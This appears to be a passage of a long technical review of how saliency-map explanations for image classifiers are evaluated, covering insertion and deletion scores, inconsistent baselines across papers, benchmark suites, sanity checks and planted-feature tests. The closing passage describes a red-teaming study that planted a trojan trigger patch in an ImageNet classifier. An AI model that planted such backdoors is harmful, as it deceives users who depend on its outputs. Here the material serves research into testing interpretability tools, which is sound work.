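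About two thirds of BEE's insertion lead over ordinary integrated gradients comes from working on the last layer, which needs no search. The search probably accounts for much of the rest. In the main comparison, the other methods ran at their recommended settings without BEE's selection step. Picking the best of eight maps raises the score even if the maps differ only by chance. If scores are normally distributed, the best of eight averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

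Increasing the number of draws from 8 to 64 raised BEE's insertion score from 51.15 to 53.12 and improved its deletion score from 11.19 to 8.47. The number of draws is another setting that affects the comparison. Barkan and colleagues chose 8 as a compromise between scores and running time.

BEE is not manipulation in the sense of Wickstrøm and colleagues, because the target is public and the test is the same for every method. The selection needs no labels, so a user can repeat it on a new photograph and get a map that scores as well as the published ones. However, the user cannot get one map that is best on all eight metrics. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that people often want a single map that does well on several metrics, and they leave that problem for future work.

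### What a high score means after optimisation

Researchers have since trained networks to produce high-scoring maps directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, keep a random number of top-ranked pixels at each training step and reward the explaining network if the classifier's output stays close to its output for the full image. Averaged over all possible numbers of pixels, this reward is the insertion score. They justify optimising these curves as a principled way to get good maps, provided that the curves measure something desirable. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains on both scores but calls them proxies with known shortcomings.

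That condition is reasonable for some purposes. A user who wants a small part of a photograph that is enough for the classifier to recognise the object should optimise insertion, which measures roughly that. But if the user wants to know how the classifier reached its decision, they need evidence that it relied on that same part. A high score cannot provide this evidence, because every metric defines a method that is optimal on it, as *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out. Conversely, for any method, one can invent a metric that ranks it first, such as closeness to that method's own maps.

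*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) tested whether high insertion scores depend on the internal channels that supported the network's original prediction. Its method optimises insertion directly, and it got the highest insertion scores on every network tested. Zhang and McMillan then switched off the most influential channels one at a time until the predicted class's probability on the intact image had fallen by half. When they reran the insertion test with those channels off, the optimised maps kept about 80% of their score.

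The network was therefore assigning the partly filled images to the right class largely through channels other than those it used for the original photograph. Zhang and McMillan also found that their optimisation could produce the predicted class from a completely black image. Their remedy blocks any optimisation step that would push the network's internal values further from those for the original photograph. This lowers the insertion score somewhat but makes it depend much more on the original channels.

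Changing the model can also raise a score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wraps a text classifier in a program that behaves differently when words are missing. The predictions and explanations for complete texts stay identical, but the faithfulness scores become nearly perfect. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how a score that was valid for early methods gradually loses its validity as researchers design later methods to raise it.

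Results on measures that were not used in the optimisation are more informative. Møller and colleagues report that their maps also do well on sensitivity to small changes in the input and on how few pixels must be removed to change the decision. The second measure is itself a removal test, so it adds less independent support. The maps also pass the random-parameter check that Pan and colleagues ran on AGI.

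*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes a stronger case for optimising a removal score when the model has been trained to handle inputs with parts missing, because the test images are then no longer out-of-distribution. But a network already in use would need retraining, which has the same drawback as in ROAR.

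## How the choice and tuning of comparison methods decide who wins

The results of a comparison depend partly on which older methods researchers choose, what code they find or write for them, and how they set step sizes and other values. Four papers with several authors in common introduced MFABA, AttEXplore, Local Attribution and AttEXplore++. They score many of the same saliency methods on the same networks, so comparing them shows how much these choices matter.

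### The same methods in four papers

The table lists insertion scores on InceptionV3 from the papers by Zhu and colleagues on MFABA (2023), AttEXplore (2024) and Local Attribution (August 2024), and from *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, which introduced AttEXplore++ in December 2024. Each column heading names the method its paper introduced. Local Attribution has two columns because that paper reran the older experiments on two sets of images, A and B. The scores in most rows match closely, which suggests that the MFABA paper used set A and the AttEXplore and AttEXplore++ papers used set B.

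| Method scored | MFABA, set A | Local Attribution, set A | AttEXplore, set B | Local Attribution, set B | AttEXplore++, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3215 | 0.3208 | 0.2268 | 0.2257 | 0.2274 |
| Plain gradient | 0.2792 | 0.5334 | 0.3974 | 0.3968 | 0.1976 |
| SmoothGrad | – | 0.3891 | 0.3010 | 0.2933 | 0.2933 |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | 0.4496 | – | – |
| BIG | 0.4840 | 0.4840 | 0.3563 | 0.3575 | 0.3565 |
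| AGI | 0.4629 | 0.5723 | 0.4243 | 0.4230 | 0.4230 |
| MFABA (better variant) | 0.5407 | 0.5385 | – | 0.3961 | 0.3961 |
| AttEXplore | – | 0.6188 | 0.4732 | 0.4632 | 0.4614 |
| Local Attribution | – | 0.6463 | – | 0.4957 | – |
| AttEXplore++ | – | – | – | – | 0.5335 |

Most scores barely change within an image set. On set B, integrated gradients, BIG and AGI all stay within about 0.001 of their first score. New images or a different scoring program would have changed every score, so neither explains the exceptions.

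AGI is one exception. On set A, its score rose from 0.4629 in the MFABA paper to 0.5723 in the Local Attribution paper, while the scores of BIG, integrated gradients and MFABA barely changed. On InceptionV3, MFABA beats AGI in the first paper but loses to it in the second. On ResNet-50, AGI was already ahead of MFABA, and its lead grew from 0.046 to 0.181.

The difference may come from AGI's settings. The MFABA experiments used up to 50 attack steps and a learning rate of 0.01 for "each method". If this included AGI, its steps were a fifth of the size Pan and colleagues used. The Local Attribution paper lists settings only for its own method, so readers can't check whether the later AGI run used the original settings.

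### Two scores for the plain gradient

Among the comparison methods, the plain gradient's score changed the most. On set B it fell from 0.3974 in the AttEXplore paper to 0.1976 in the AttEXplore++ paper. The score for expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs, rose from 0.2364 to 0.3035, and the score for guided integrated gradients, which adapts its path to the image, fell from 0.2584 to 0.2266.

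The plain gradient uses no random numbers and has no settings, so neither a new seed nor poor tuning can explain the drop in its score. The same gap appears on set A, but there the earlier paper has the lower score. The next table gives the lower score divided by the higher one for each set.

| Network | Set A: lower and higher score | Ratio | Set B: lower and higher score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
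| InceptionV3 | 0.2792, 0.5334 | 0.52 | 0.1976, 0.3974 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1441, 0.3154 | 0.46 | 0.1229, 0.2560 | 0.48 |
| VGG16 | 0.1018, 0.2703 | 0.38 | 0.0775, 0.2089 | 0.37 |

The ratios differ between networks but are almost the same for both image sets, so the papers probably used two versions of the plain gradient, each of which gives consistent results. On the transformer MaxViT-T, however, the score is 0.481 in both the Local Attribution and AttEXplore++ papers.

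One possible cause is how each program treats the sign of the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values, which rank a pixel with a strongly negative gradient near the top, whereas a program that keeps the sign ranks it near the bottom. MFABA's version with signed steps gives credits close to the absolute gradients, because it moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of its gradient. Consistent with this explanation, the higher plain-gradient scores are close to MFABA's on all three convolutional networks (0.397 and 0.396 on InceptionV3). This is only a guess, and it explains the unchanged score on MaxViT-T only if the earlier runs on that network had already used the other treatment of the sign.

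The public descriptions of the code don't explain why the plain gradient's scores differ. Zhu and colleagues' instructions for AttEXplore name the programs that make and score the maps but don't define the plain gradient. The page for their MFABA code repeats the lower scores without comment. The cause is unknown and could be an ordinary programming choice. There is no sign that anyone changed the plain gradient to make a new method look better. The AttEXplore paper used the higher-scoring version, which made its own method's lead smaller.

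The effect on the conclusions is still large. With the higher score, AGI leads the plain gradient by 0.027 on InceptionV3, about the same as the 0.024 in Pan and colleagues' original table. With the lower score, it leads by 0.225. A reader of only the AttEXplore++ paper would conclude that attacking the model more than doubles the simplest method's score, while a reader of the AttEXplore paper would see a small gain for much more computation.

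### A revised pixel ranking

The comparisons also depend on how the scoring program ranks a pixel's three colour values, each of which can have its own credit. Zhu and colleagues report that older programs, including those released with AGI, BIG and MFABA, ranked the red, green and blue values separately. They consider this a bias, because the test should treat every input value alike, and they ranked all the values together for their main results.

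Replacing separate rankings with a single ranking lowered every method's score on InceptionV3, but by different amounts. On set A, Local Attribution's lead over AttEXplore grew from 0.028 to 0.101. On VGG16, AttEXplore was slightly ahead with separate rankings (0.443 to 0.437), but Local Attribution won with a single ranking (0.421 to 0.299).

A single ranking is reasonable, but neither it nor separate rankings restore a pixel's three values together, so both can briefly produce colours that were never in the photograph. Zhu and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the scores under both rules. The AttEXplore++ paper, published four months later, seems to have gone back to separate rankings, since its scores for AGI, BIG and SmoothGrad nearly match the unrevised ones.

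The lower version of the plain gradient's score also appears under the single-ranking rule, but that rule did not cause the score to halve. On set A, the plain gradient scored 0.312 and MFABA 0.323. On set B, they scored 0.070 and 0.228. The MaxViT-T columns in the table of set B figures exactly repeat the VGG16 columns, which is a copying error.

### Methods missing from the comparison

Grad-CAM appears in only one of the four papers, AttEXplore. There it scored higher than AGI on InceptionV3 (0.4496 against 0.4243) and VGG16 (0.3169 against 0.2585), but much lower on ResNet-50 (0.2541 against 0.3796).

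Grad-CAM could arguably be left out of the comparison. Its late-layer map is coarse and has to be stretched to the size of the image. Zhu and colleagues do not count it as a true attribution method for this reason, and they also object that it fails the axioms behind integrated gradients. Its insertion score may also be partly due to its smooth, spread-out maps, which tend to do well on insertion and badly on deletion. Its deletion score on InceptionV3, where lower is better, was 0.1084, compared with 0.0439 for AGI.

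These are good reasons to interpret Grad-CAM's score cautiously, but not to leave it out of the table. If a coarse map can outscore AGI, readers need to know that before they take a high insertion score as evidence that a method credits individual pixels accurately. Going by the earlier scores, AttEXplore++ would still have ranked first on all three networks with Grad-CAM included.

Some of the summary figures in the AttEXplore paper leave out Grad-CAM. Zhu and colleagues report that AttEXplore's insertion score on InceptionV3 was 20.59 percentage points above the average of the other algorithms. That number matches the table only if the average excludes AGI, which they discuss separately, and Grad-CAM. Including Grad-CAM reduces the lead to 18.6 points.

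The speed test omits Grad-CAM and the plain gradient on the grounds that they are less accurate than AttEXplore. Yet integrated gradients is among the five included methods, which are supposed to perform nearly as well as AttEXplore, even though its insertion score on InceptionV3 is about half of Grad-CAM's. Omitting the plain gradient affects the speed comparison because that method computes one gradient per image, while AttEXplore, with 20 copies and 10 steps, computes 200.

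AttEXplore++ discusses Local Attribution as related work but does not include it in the comparison, even though all four developers of Local Attribution also worked on AttEXplore++. The next table collects the published scores on set B.

| Network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | AGI | Local Attribution | AttEXplore++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.4496 | 0.2933 | 0.4230 | 0.4957 | 0.5335 |
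| ResNet-50 | 0.2541 | 0.2330 | 0.3792 | 0.4467 | 0.4377 |
| VGG16 | 0.3169 | 0.1407 | 0.2725 | 0.3202 | 0.3494 |
| MaxViT-T | – | 0.6432 | 0.6079 | 0.6764 | 0.6368 |

Local Attribution wins on ResNet-50 and MaxViT-T, and AttEXplore++ wins on the other two networks. Averaged over all four, Local Attribution scores 0.485 and AttEXplore++ scores 0.489. Comparing scores across papers is less reliable than testing the methods together, but most of the methods tested in both papers have nearly identical scores in each, so the comparison is reasonable.

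In the AttEXplore++ paper's own table, SmoothGrad also beats AttEXplore++ on MaxViT-T, including on deletion score (0.1119 against 0.1750). The paper nevertheless describes AttEXplore++ as superior on all five networks.

### AttEXplore's perturbation size

Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes for the noise that AttEXplore adds to its copies of the image, and used the largest, 48, for their main results. That size also had the best insertion score on all three networks.

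| Noise size | InceptionV3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4637 | 0.3962 | 0.3065 |
| 16 | 0.4644 | 0.4022 | 0.3096 |
| 24 | 0.4659 | 0.4071 | 0.3121 |
| 32 | 0.4675 | 0.4109 | 0.3142 |
| 40 | 0.4714 | 0.4157 | 0.3161 |
| 48 | 0.4732 | 0.4197 | 0.3186 |

How much the noise size matters depends on which method AttEXplore is compared with. AttEXplore beats AGI at every noise size, but on ResNet-50 its lead more than doubles from the smallest size to the largest, from 0.017 to 0.040. On VGG16, AttEXplore beats Grad-CAM's score of 0.3169 only at size 48, by 0.0017.

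Zhu and colleagues write that they achieved their results "without fine-tuning", and they did pass up some possible gains. More copies of the image would have raised the insertion score slightly on InceptionV3, and the scores were still rising at noise size 48. However, they tested several noise sizes for AttEXplore and report no such test for AGI or BIG, whose scores also depend on their settings.

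The AttEXplore++ paper ran AttEXplore at size 16 as a comparison method and reported a score of 0.4614 for it on InceptionV3. AttEXplore++ beats that score by 0.072 and the score in AttEXplore's own paper by 0.060.

The smaller size has some justification, because *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* reports that AttEXplore got worse on convolutional networks as the noise size rose from 8 to 24. The earlier paper found that it improved over the same range on three such networks. Neither paper explains the disagreement, but it shows that the best setting in one paper may not be the best in the next, even for the same method and networks.

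### A separate attack for each network

AttEXplore++ has more room for tuning than any other method in the comparison, because it uses whichever of nine attacks scored best on each network. The other methods each have one row of scores, with no mention of a similar search. The next table shows what AttEXplore++ would have scored using only MIG or only GRA, the two strongest attacks, on every network.

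| Version | InceptionV3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttEXplore | 0.4614 | 0.4116 | 0.3032 | 0.5882 | 0.4724 | 0.447 |
| MIG everywhere | 0.5335 | 0.4348 | 0.3494 | 0.5251 | 0.4977 | 0.468 |
| GRA everywhere | 0.4968 | 0.4377 | 0.3257 | 0.6363 | 0.4096 | 0.461 |
| AttEXplore++ (best for each) | 0.5335 | 0.4377 | 0.3494 | 0.6368 | 0.4977 | 0.491 |

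Using MIG on every network gives an average lead of 0.021 over AttEXplore. Choosing between MIG and GRA for each network raises the lead to 0.044, so about half of it comes from the choice. MIG loses to both AttEXplore and AGI on MaxViT-T, and GRA loses to AttEXplore on ViT-B/16.

Someone with a new network would not know in advance which attack to use. They could legitimately run all nine on a sample of images and keep the best, but this selection would be part of the method, so its computing time should count too.

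The description of the choice also wrongly attributes the VGG16 result to GRA. The insertion and deletion scores (0.3494 and 0.0239) are exactly those of MIG, while GRA scored 0.3257 and 0.0244. A researcher who followed the text would get worse scores and might suspect their own code. The discussion of the attacks also wrongly credits GRA with the best score on ViT-B/16, which belongs to MIG.

Another error makes AttEXplore++ look worse than it is. The abstract gives an average improvement of 7.57% over AttEXplore and 32.62% over other algorithms. Those are exactly the figures you get by adding up the improvements on the five networks, each as a share of AttEXplore++'s own score, and dividing by six. Dividing by five gives 9.1% and 39.1%.

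### Choosing settings on the test images

Choosing a method's setting by its score on the test images gives the method an advantage even if all its settings are equally good. Suppose a researcher tries six settings of a new method and one setting of an old method, and all seven have the same true score. Each is equally likely to get the highest measured score by luck, so the new method comes first six times out of seven. With nine settings, it comes first nine times out of ten. If luck on each of five networks were independent, the new method with nine settings would win on all five 59% of the time, compared with 3% if each method had only one setting.

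The next table shows a simulation of one such run with invented numbers. Every true score is 0.450, and each measured score differs from it by a few thousandths due to chance.

| Entry | Score on the images used for choosing | Score on new images |
|---|---|---|
| New method, setting 1 | 0.447 | 0.451 |
| New method, setting 2 | 0.452 | 0.448 |
| New method, setting 3 | 0.449 | 0.453 |
| New method, setting 4 | 0.456 | 0.449 |
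| New method, setting 5 | 0.444 | 0.450 |
| New method, setting 6 | 0.451 | 0.452 |
| Old method | 0.450 | 0.451 |

The researcher picks setting 4 and reports a win of 0.456 to 0.450. On new images, the same setting loses 0.449 to 0.451. Choosing the setting on one set of images and reporting the score on another removes this bias.

Luck probably had little effect on the results in the two AttEXplore papers. The scores rise with every increase in noise size on all three networks, which is too regular to be chance. On ViT-B/16, MIG beats GRA by 0.088, a very large gap for an average over 1,000 images. The selected versions would probably also score well on new photographs.

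Testing on new images would not fix the other problem, which is that only the new method's settings were searched. Suppose the old method in the example had a setting with a true score of 0.470 that nobody tried. The new method might then win on one image set after another, even though the old one would score higher at that setting. AGI's jump from 0.4629 to 0.5723 shows how large such a difference can be. It is bigger than AttEXplore++'s lead over AttEXplore on any of the five networks.

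Zhu and colleagues' toolkit, ABE, combines 17 saliency methods and can also pick explanations automatically, using measures such as the insertion and deletion scores. Running every method through one program could prevent discrepancies like the one in the plain gradient's scores, but ABE's automatic selection has the same weakness as BEE's.

### Neglected comparison methods in recommender systems

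Badly tuned comparison methods produced apparent progress in research on recommender systems, which predict what a person will like. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) re-examined a standard test on MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings. Over about five years, a series of papers had reported new methods that predicted these ratings better than matrix factorisation, an older method that describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.

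Rendle and colleagues reran matrix factorisation with a careful setup. It did much better than the newer papers had reported and beat the published results of all the new methods. The apparent progress had come from comparing the new methods against weak versions of an old one.

Rendle and colleagues contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a contest with a million-dollar award for better film predictions, where many teams competed for years on the same data and worked very hard to get good results from simple methods. They conclude that a comparison is questionable unless it uses a standard test on which the research community has tuned the older methods extensively. They also warn that statistical significance and reproducible code are not enough. Rerunning a badly tuned method gives the same poor score, and with enough data its deficit will be statistically significant.

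The saliency papers show a similar pattern on a smaller scale, but saliency maps have no known answer to check against. Film ratings do, so a tuned method that predicts hidden ratings more accurately is better at the task. Tuning AGI for insertion would show how high it can score, but not whether its maps had become more faithful. Careful tuning can therefore correct a false claim about scores, but it can't settle which map is right.

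### The case for default settings

Researchers can reply that running older methods at fixed default settings takes little effort and is transparent. Anyone can check a default, and nobody has to trust the inventor of a new method to tune the older ones well. Defaults also reflect how most people use a method, and they keep older methods from being tuned just to produce high insertion scores.

Computing time is a weak reason not to tune the comparison methods in these tests. At the speeds in the AttEXplore paper, making 1,000 AGI maps takes about 19 minutes on one graphics card, so trying six settings would take under two hours. Trying six settings for each of the five comparison methods in the speed test would take a little over three hours, not counting the time to score the maps. Researchers with enough computing power to test nine attacks on five networks could run this too. Computing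 time would be a much stronger reason for a method that takes minutes per image.

Transparency is a better argument for using defaults, but only if the paper states them. The AttEXplore, Local Attribution and AttEXplore++ papers list settings for their own methods but not for most of their rivals. "Default" can also be ambiguous. According to the instructions for the AttEXplore code, users can change the settings to match those in the paper, so the code's defaults may differ from the published ones, as they do for AGI. Stating the settings would not have prevented the plain gradient from getting two different scores, because it has no settings.

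A comparison that uses default settings is most convincing when every method, including the new one, runs on its defaults. AttEXplore would then use one noise size chosen in advance, and AttEXplore++ would use one attack on all five networks. The new method would still have some advantage, because its inventors usually choose its defaults after seeing how it scores on similar images and networks, while an older method's defaults come from other experiments. AGI's defaults of 20 classes and a step size of 0.05, for example, come from tests on InceptionV3 and ResNet152, not MaxViT-T.

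## Benchmark suites, dummy methods and tests with known answers

In most of the comparisons so far, the people who chose the settings and the competing methods were also testing a method of their own. Researchers have tried to make results depend less on those choices by scoring many existing methods under one protocol, by adding uninformative maps that a sound metric should rank low, and by building test images for which they know which parts a map should highlight.

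### Meta-Rank

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues introduced Meta-Rank, a public benchmark that scores eight established saliency methods, including the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP. It covers six convolutional networks and four datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes), Places-365 (scenes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite pictures). They tested 13 pairs of network and dataset, removing pixels from the most relevant to the least and then in the reverse order. This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the eight methods.

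They then computed the rank correlation between pairs of rankings and called correlations above 0.8 strong. For scale, moving the best of eight methods down to fifth place gives a correlation of 0.76.

| What differed between the two rankings | Pairs with strong agreement |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

For a ResNet-18 trained on the aerial pictures, the rankings barely changed between epochs 100 and 200 of a single training run. This doesn't test whether they would stay stable if someone retrained the network with a new seed.

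To get one leaderboard from 26 conflicting rankings, Meta-Rank gives each method a score κ. If P is the share of cases in which method p ranks above method q, the scores should satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A method that beats another in 20 of 26 cases should score log(20/6) = 1.20 higher. Gradient × input came first (2.32), followed by integrated gradients (2.07) and DeepLIFT (1.08), which passes differences from a reference input back through the network. The plain gradient scored −0.05, and deconvolution, an early relative of guided backpropagation, came last (−3.97). The top two methods nearly tied, since a gap of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases, or 14 or 15 of 26.

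The top three methods all multiply a slope, or something like one, by the pixel's value or by its difference from a reference. Picard and colleagues showed that on linear models a removal test with a zero fill favours this kind of ranking. Meta-Rank removes pixels by feature ablation, which usually means setting them to zero. Duan and colleagues expect a wide range of test cases to neutralise the bias that removal introduces, but averaging can't cancel a bias that all 26 cases share. The aerial pictures also supply 10 of the 26 cases, which gives them more weight than any other dataset.

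### Results that change with the dataset

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, lists 17 saliency methods (though the text once says 14) and evaluates them with 14 metrics on eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. For every metric, it uses a paired t-test to check whether a method scores better than a random map on the same images.

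Even similar datasets gave different results. Gevaert and colleagues trained the same simple architecture on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which both consist of small greyscale images in ten classes. On MNIST, most methods beat the random map on nearly all metrics, but on FashionMNIST, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and the variants of Grad-CAM did much worse than the rest.

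They also compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a method that builds on it and needs more computation, by counting the images on which each one scored better. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the two were much closer, and on MNIST DeepLIFT scored better on most images for almost all metrics. Someone who tested only on MNIST would therefore have recommended DeepLIFT, even though DeepSHAP did better on ImageNet.

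On the larger images, methods that produce coarse maps tended to do well on the metrics where methods that produce fine ones did badly, and vice versa. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of method may need different tests, one for regions and one for single pixels.

They conclude that anyone choosing a saliency method should run the metrics on their own data and model. Meta-Rank's results support this advice better than they support its leaderboard. Only 5 of 18 pairs of rankings agree strongly across datasets, so a method's average position is weak evidence of how it will do on, say, a hospital's X-rays. The leaderboard is more useful for checking new methods, because one that wins only on ImageNet would have trouble ranking high.

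### What toolkits standardise

Toolkits let researchers run published metrics without writing their own code. Quantus, by Hedström and colleagues, sorts its metrics into six groups, which *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists as faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. Researchers keep adding to it, as with *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), which contributed code that compares an explanation's score with that of its inverse. OpenXAI (Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) offers datasets, trained models and metrics for tabular data, such as loan records. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, point out that such toolkits only handle particular types of data, so OpenXAI is of little help with saliency maps for photographs.

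A shared toolkit removes differences between programs, such as the unexplained ones behind the plain gradient's two scores, but only if everyone also takes the saliency methods from the same source. Users still have to choose the settings, so two laboratories could both truthfully report "evaluated with Quantus" and have incomparable numbers. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, ran 14 Quantus metrics and had to pick the fill value, the number of removal steps (224 on ImageNet) and the patch size (14 by 14 pixels). They also changed the output of one metric, which tests whether confidence rises steadily as pixels are restored, because nearly every map failed the test. To limit computing time, they used only ten random samples per image for the robustness metrics, and scoring a single method on one of these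 metrics still took about 22 hours.

### Dummy methods

Stassin and colleagues used the toolkit to test the metrics themselves. Alongside nine real saliency methods, they scored three dummies that ignore the model:

- a random map;
- a Sobel filter, which marks edges;
- a fixed blob in the middle of the picture, the same for every image.

They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with one.

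Some metrics should rank a dummy method highly. Robustness metrics measure how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, and the fixed blob never changes, so it correctly ranks first on two of them. The Sobel filter should rank low, because small changes to a picture create new edges, but it ranked among the best methods on the third robustness metric, the Local Lipschitz Estimate.

The faithfulness metrics did worst. None of the six consistently ranked all three dummies low across the networks and datasets. On ResNet-50, the random map ranked well on pixel flipping (another name for the deletion score) and on a version that removes patches. It probably did well on pixel flipping because removing pixels in random order leaves scattered holes that disrupt the whole photograph. On another faithfulness metric, the blob came first or last depending on the dataset.

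A high rank for an edge detector is weaker evidence against a metric than a high rank for a random map, because networks use edges and an edge map may happen to resemble what a particular network relies on. The same edge map can't be right for two networks that rely on different things, so a better test would check whether the edge detector still ranks high on a network known to rely on something other than edges.

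### The model-randomisation check

The best-known use of this idea changes the model instead of the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). Changing the weights changes the map, as it should. The first check applies the same reasoning to deep networks by randomising the parameters, either cumulatively across layers or one layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after. Pan and colleagues ran this check on AGI. A second check, which Wang and colleagues describe in their review, trains another network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels.

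Only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), and for some methods the maps changed by numerical measures but looked much the same. Later work has raised several objections to the check.

The test result depends on the data. Maps for a trained network and for a random one may both show a digit simply because it is the only object in the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore combined several objects in each image and let only one of them determine the label. On these images, the plain gradient passed, and so did guided backpropagation, the standard example of a method that fails.

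Gevaert and colleagues reran the check on all eight datasets and counted an absolute rank correlation above 0.2 as a failure. Guided backpropagation failed on every dataset, while the plain gradient and integrated gradients passed on all of them. XRAI, a region-based version of integrated gradients, passed on MNIST, where its inventors had tested it, but failed on others. ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, failed on many datasets, although its inventors had reported a pass after inspecting the maps by eye.

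Ignoring the sign of the correlation also makes the check treat opposite maps as identical. If randomisation turned the credits 3, 1, −1, −3 into −3, −1, 1, 3, every pixel's credit would change sign, but the correlation would be −1, which the check would count as 1.

Noise in a method's maps helps it pass the randomisation check. Gevaert and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hedström and others that a purely random process gets the best possible score on the check's similarity measures. Stassin and colleagues found that their random map ranked well on the randomisation metrics because it was different every time. This matters for AGI because it draws wrong classes at random. Unless the seed was fixed, part of the change that its inventors reported would have appeared on the intact network too. Comparing that change with the difference between two seeds on the intact network would separate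 the effect of randomising the network from the effect of the random draw.

None of these critics disputes that a useful map must depend on the model. But passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, and researchers sometimes read more into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which the test can't establish.

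### Image mosaics

Putting several photographs into one picture gives a partly known answer without altering the network. Fresz and colleagues, building on earlier work by Arias-Duart and others, arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid. Two show the class to be explained and two show other classes. If the network can tell the classes apart, then in a grid of tabby cats and sports cars, credit for "tabby" should fall on the cats. The main score is precision, the share of positive credit that lands on the right photographs. A map with positive credits of 6 and 2 on the cats and 1 and 1 on the cars has a precision of 0.8, and a random map gets about 0.5.

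They added further scores for methods that also give negative credit, such as specificity, the negative share of the credit on the wrong photographs.

The tests covered eight methods on ResNet50 and VGG11. Integrated gradients scored close to random on most metrics, but slightly better on precision for cats and cars. LRP and SHAP did best overall on ImageNet, but the highest average specificity there for ResNet50 was still below 0.6.

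The methods' rankings were much more consistent from image to image with mosaics than with removal tests. Krippendorff's alpha for precision on ResNet50 was 0.88 for cats and cars and 0.71 for ImageNet, while the highest value Tomsett and colleagues found for removal on CIFAR-10 was 0.48. On VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6.

Consistency doesn't make the scores valid. A low precision can mean a bad map, or a good map of a network that confuses the classes. To show this, Fresz and colleagues included mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, and precision fell. They also acknowledge that the score is easy to game, since a map that highlights only one pixel, in the right photograph, gets a perfect precision.

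### Planted watermarks

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, controlled what the network learned as well as what the picture showed. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs:

- **Informative:** a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Uninformative:** the same watermark on half of each.
- **Absent:** no watermarks.

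The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog gets a higher dog score than a random cat, was 0.92 on pictures with the informative watermark and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class.

Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average credit in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without for all three groups, although it should have been highest for the first group if the maps reflected what the networks had learned. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training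 explained at most 3%. The maps gave the watermark the most credit in networks trained without watermarks, and a plain edge filter produced a similar pattern.

Inverting the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, did not change how the pictures looked and barely changed the networks' accuracy. One version of LRP and a relative of SHAP now gave the watermarked area less credit with the watermark than without it, as did integrated gradients for the two groups trained with watermarks. This is again the blind spot of a zero reference input, because the bright watermark now consists of low numbers and the factor (x − x′) shrinks its credit. The credit these methods assign depends largely on the pixels' numerical values, and visual prominence matters only to the extent that it coincides with high values.

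The study is strong evidence against a common use of saliency maps, which is to conclude from a highlighted watermark that the network has learned to use it as a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because a feature can affect a model's output without being useful for the task. A watermark unrelated to the class still covers part of the animal, and a network may need to take it into account. Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures carried one, so a faithful map should give the watermarks some importance.

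Clark and colleagues also took absolute values before comparing the maps. A network that has learned "watermark means dog" should give the watermark positive credit for "dog", and a network for which the watermark is only a distraction might not. Absolute values remove this difference, so signed maps might have separated the groups better. The study used only one type of network and default settings.

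This result matters for every test with a planted answer, because a method can find a planted feature that is bright or has sharp edges without reflecting the model at all. The same objection applies to the test in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that uses digits with a bright corner encoding the class.

### Planted backdoors and adversarial patches

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors (also called trojans), which make a network output a particular wrong class when a trigger is present. They fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on data in which about one picture in 3,000 carried a given 64 by 64 pixel patch and a false label. For example, adding a smiley emoji made the network classify 95.8% of pictures as "bullfrog".

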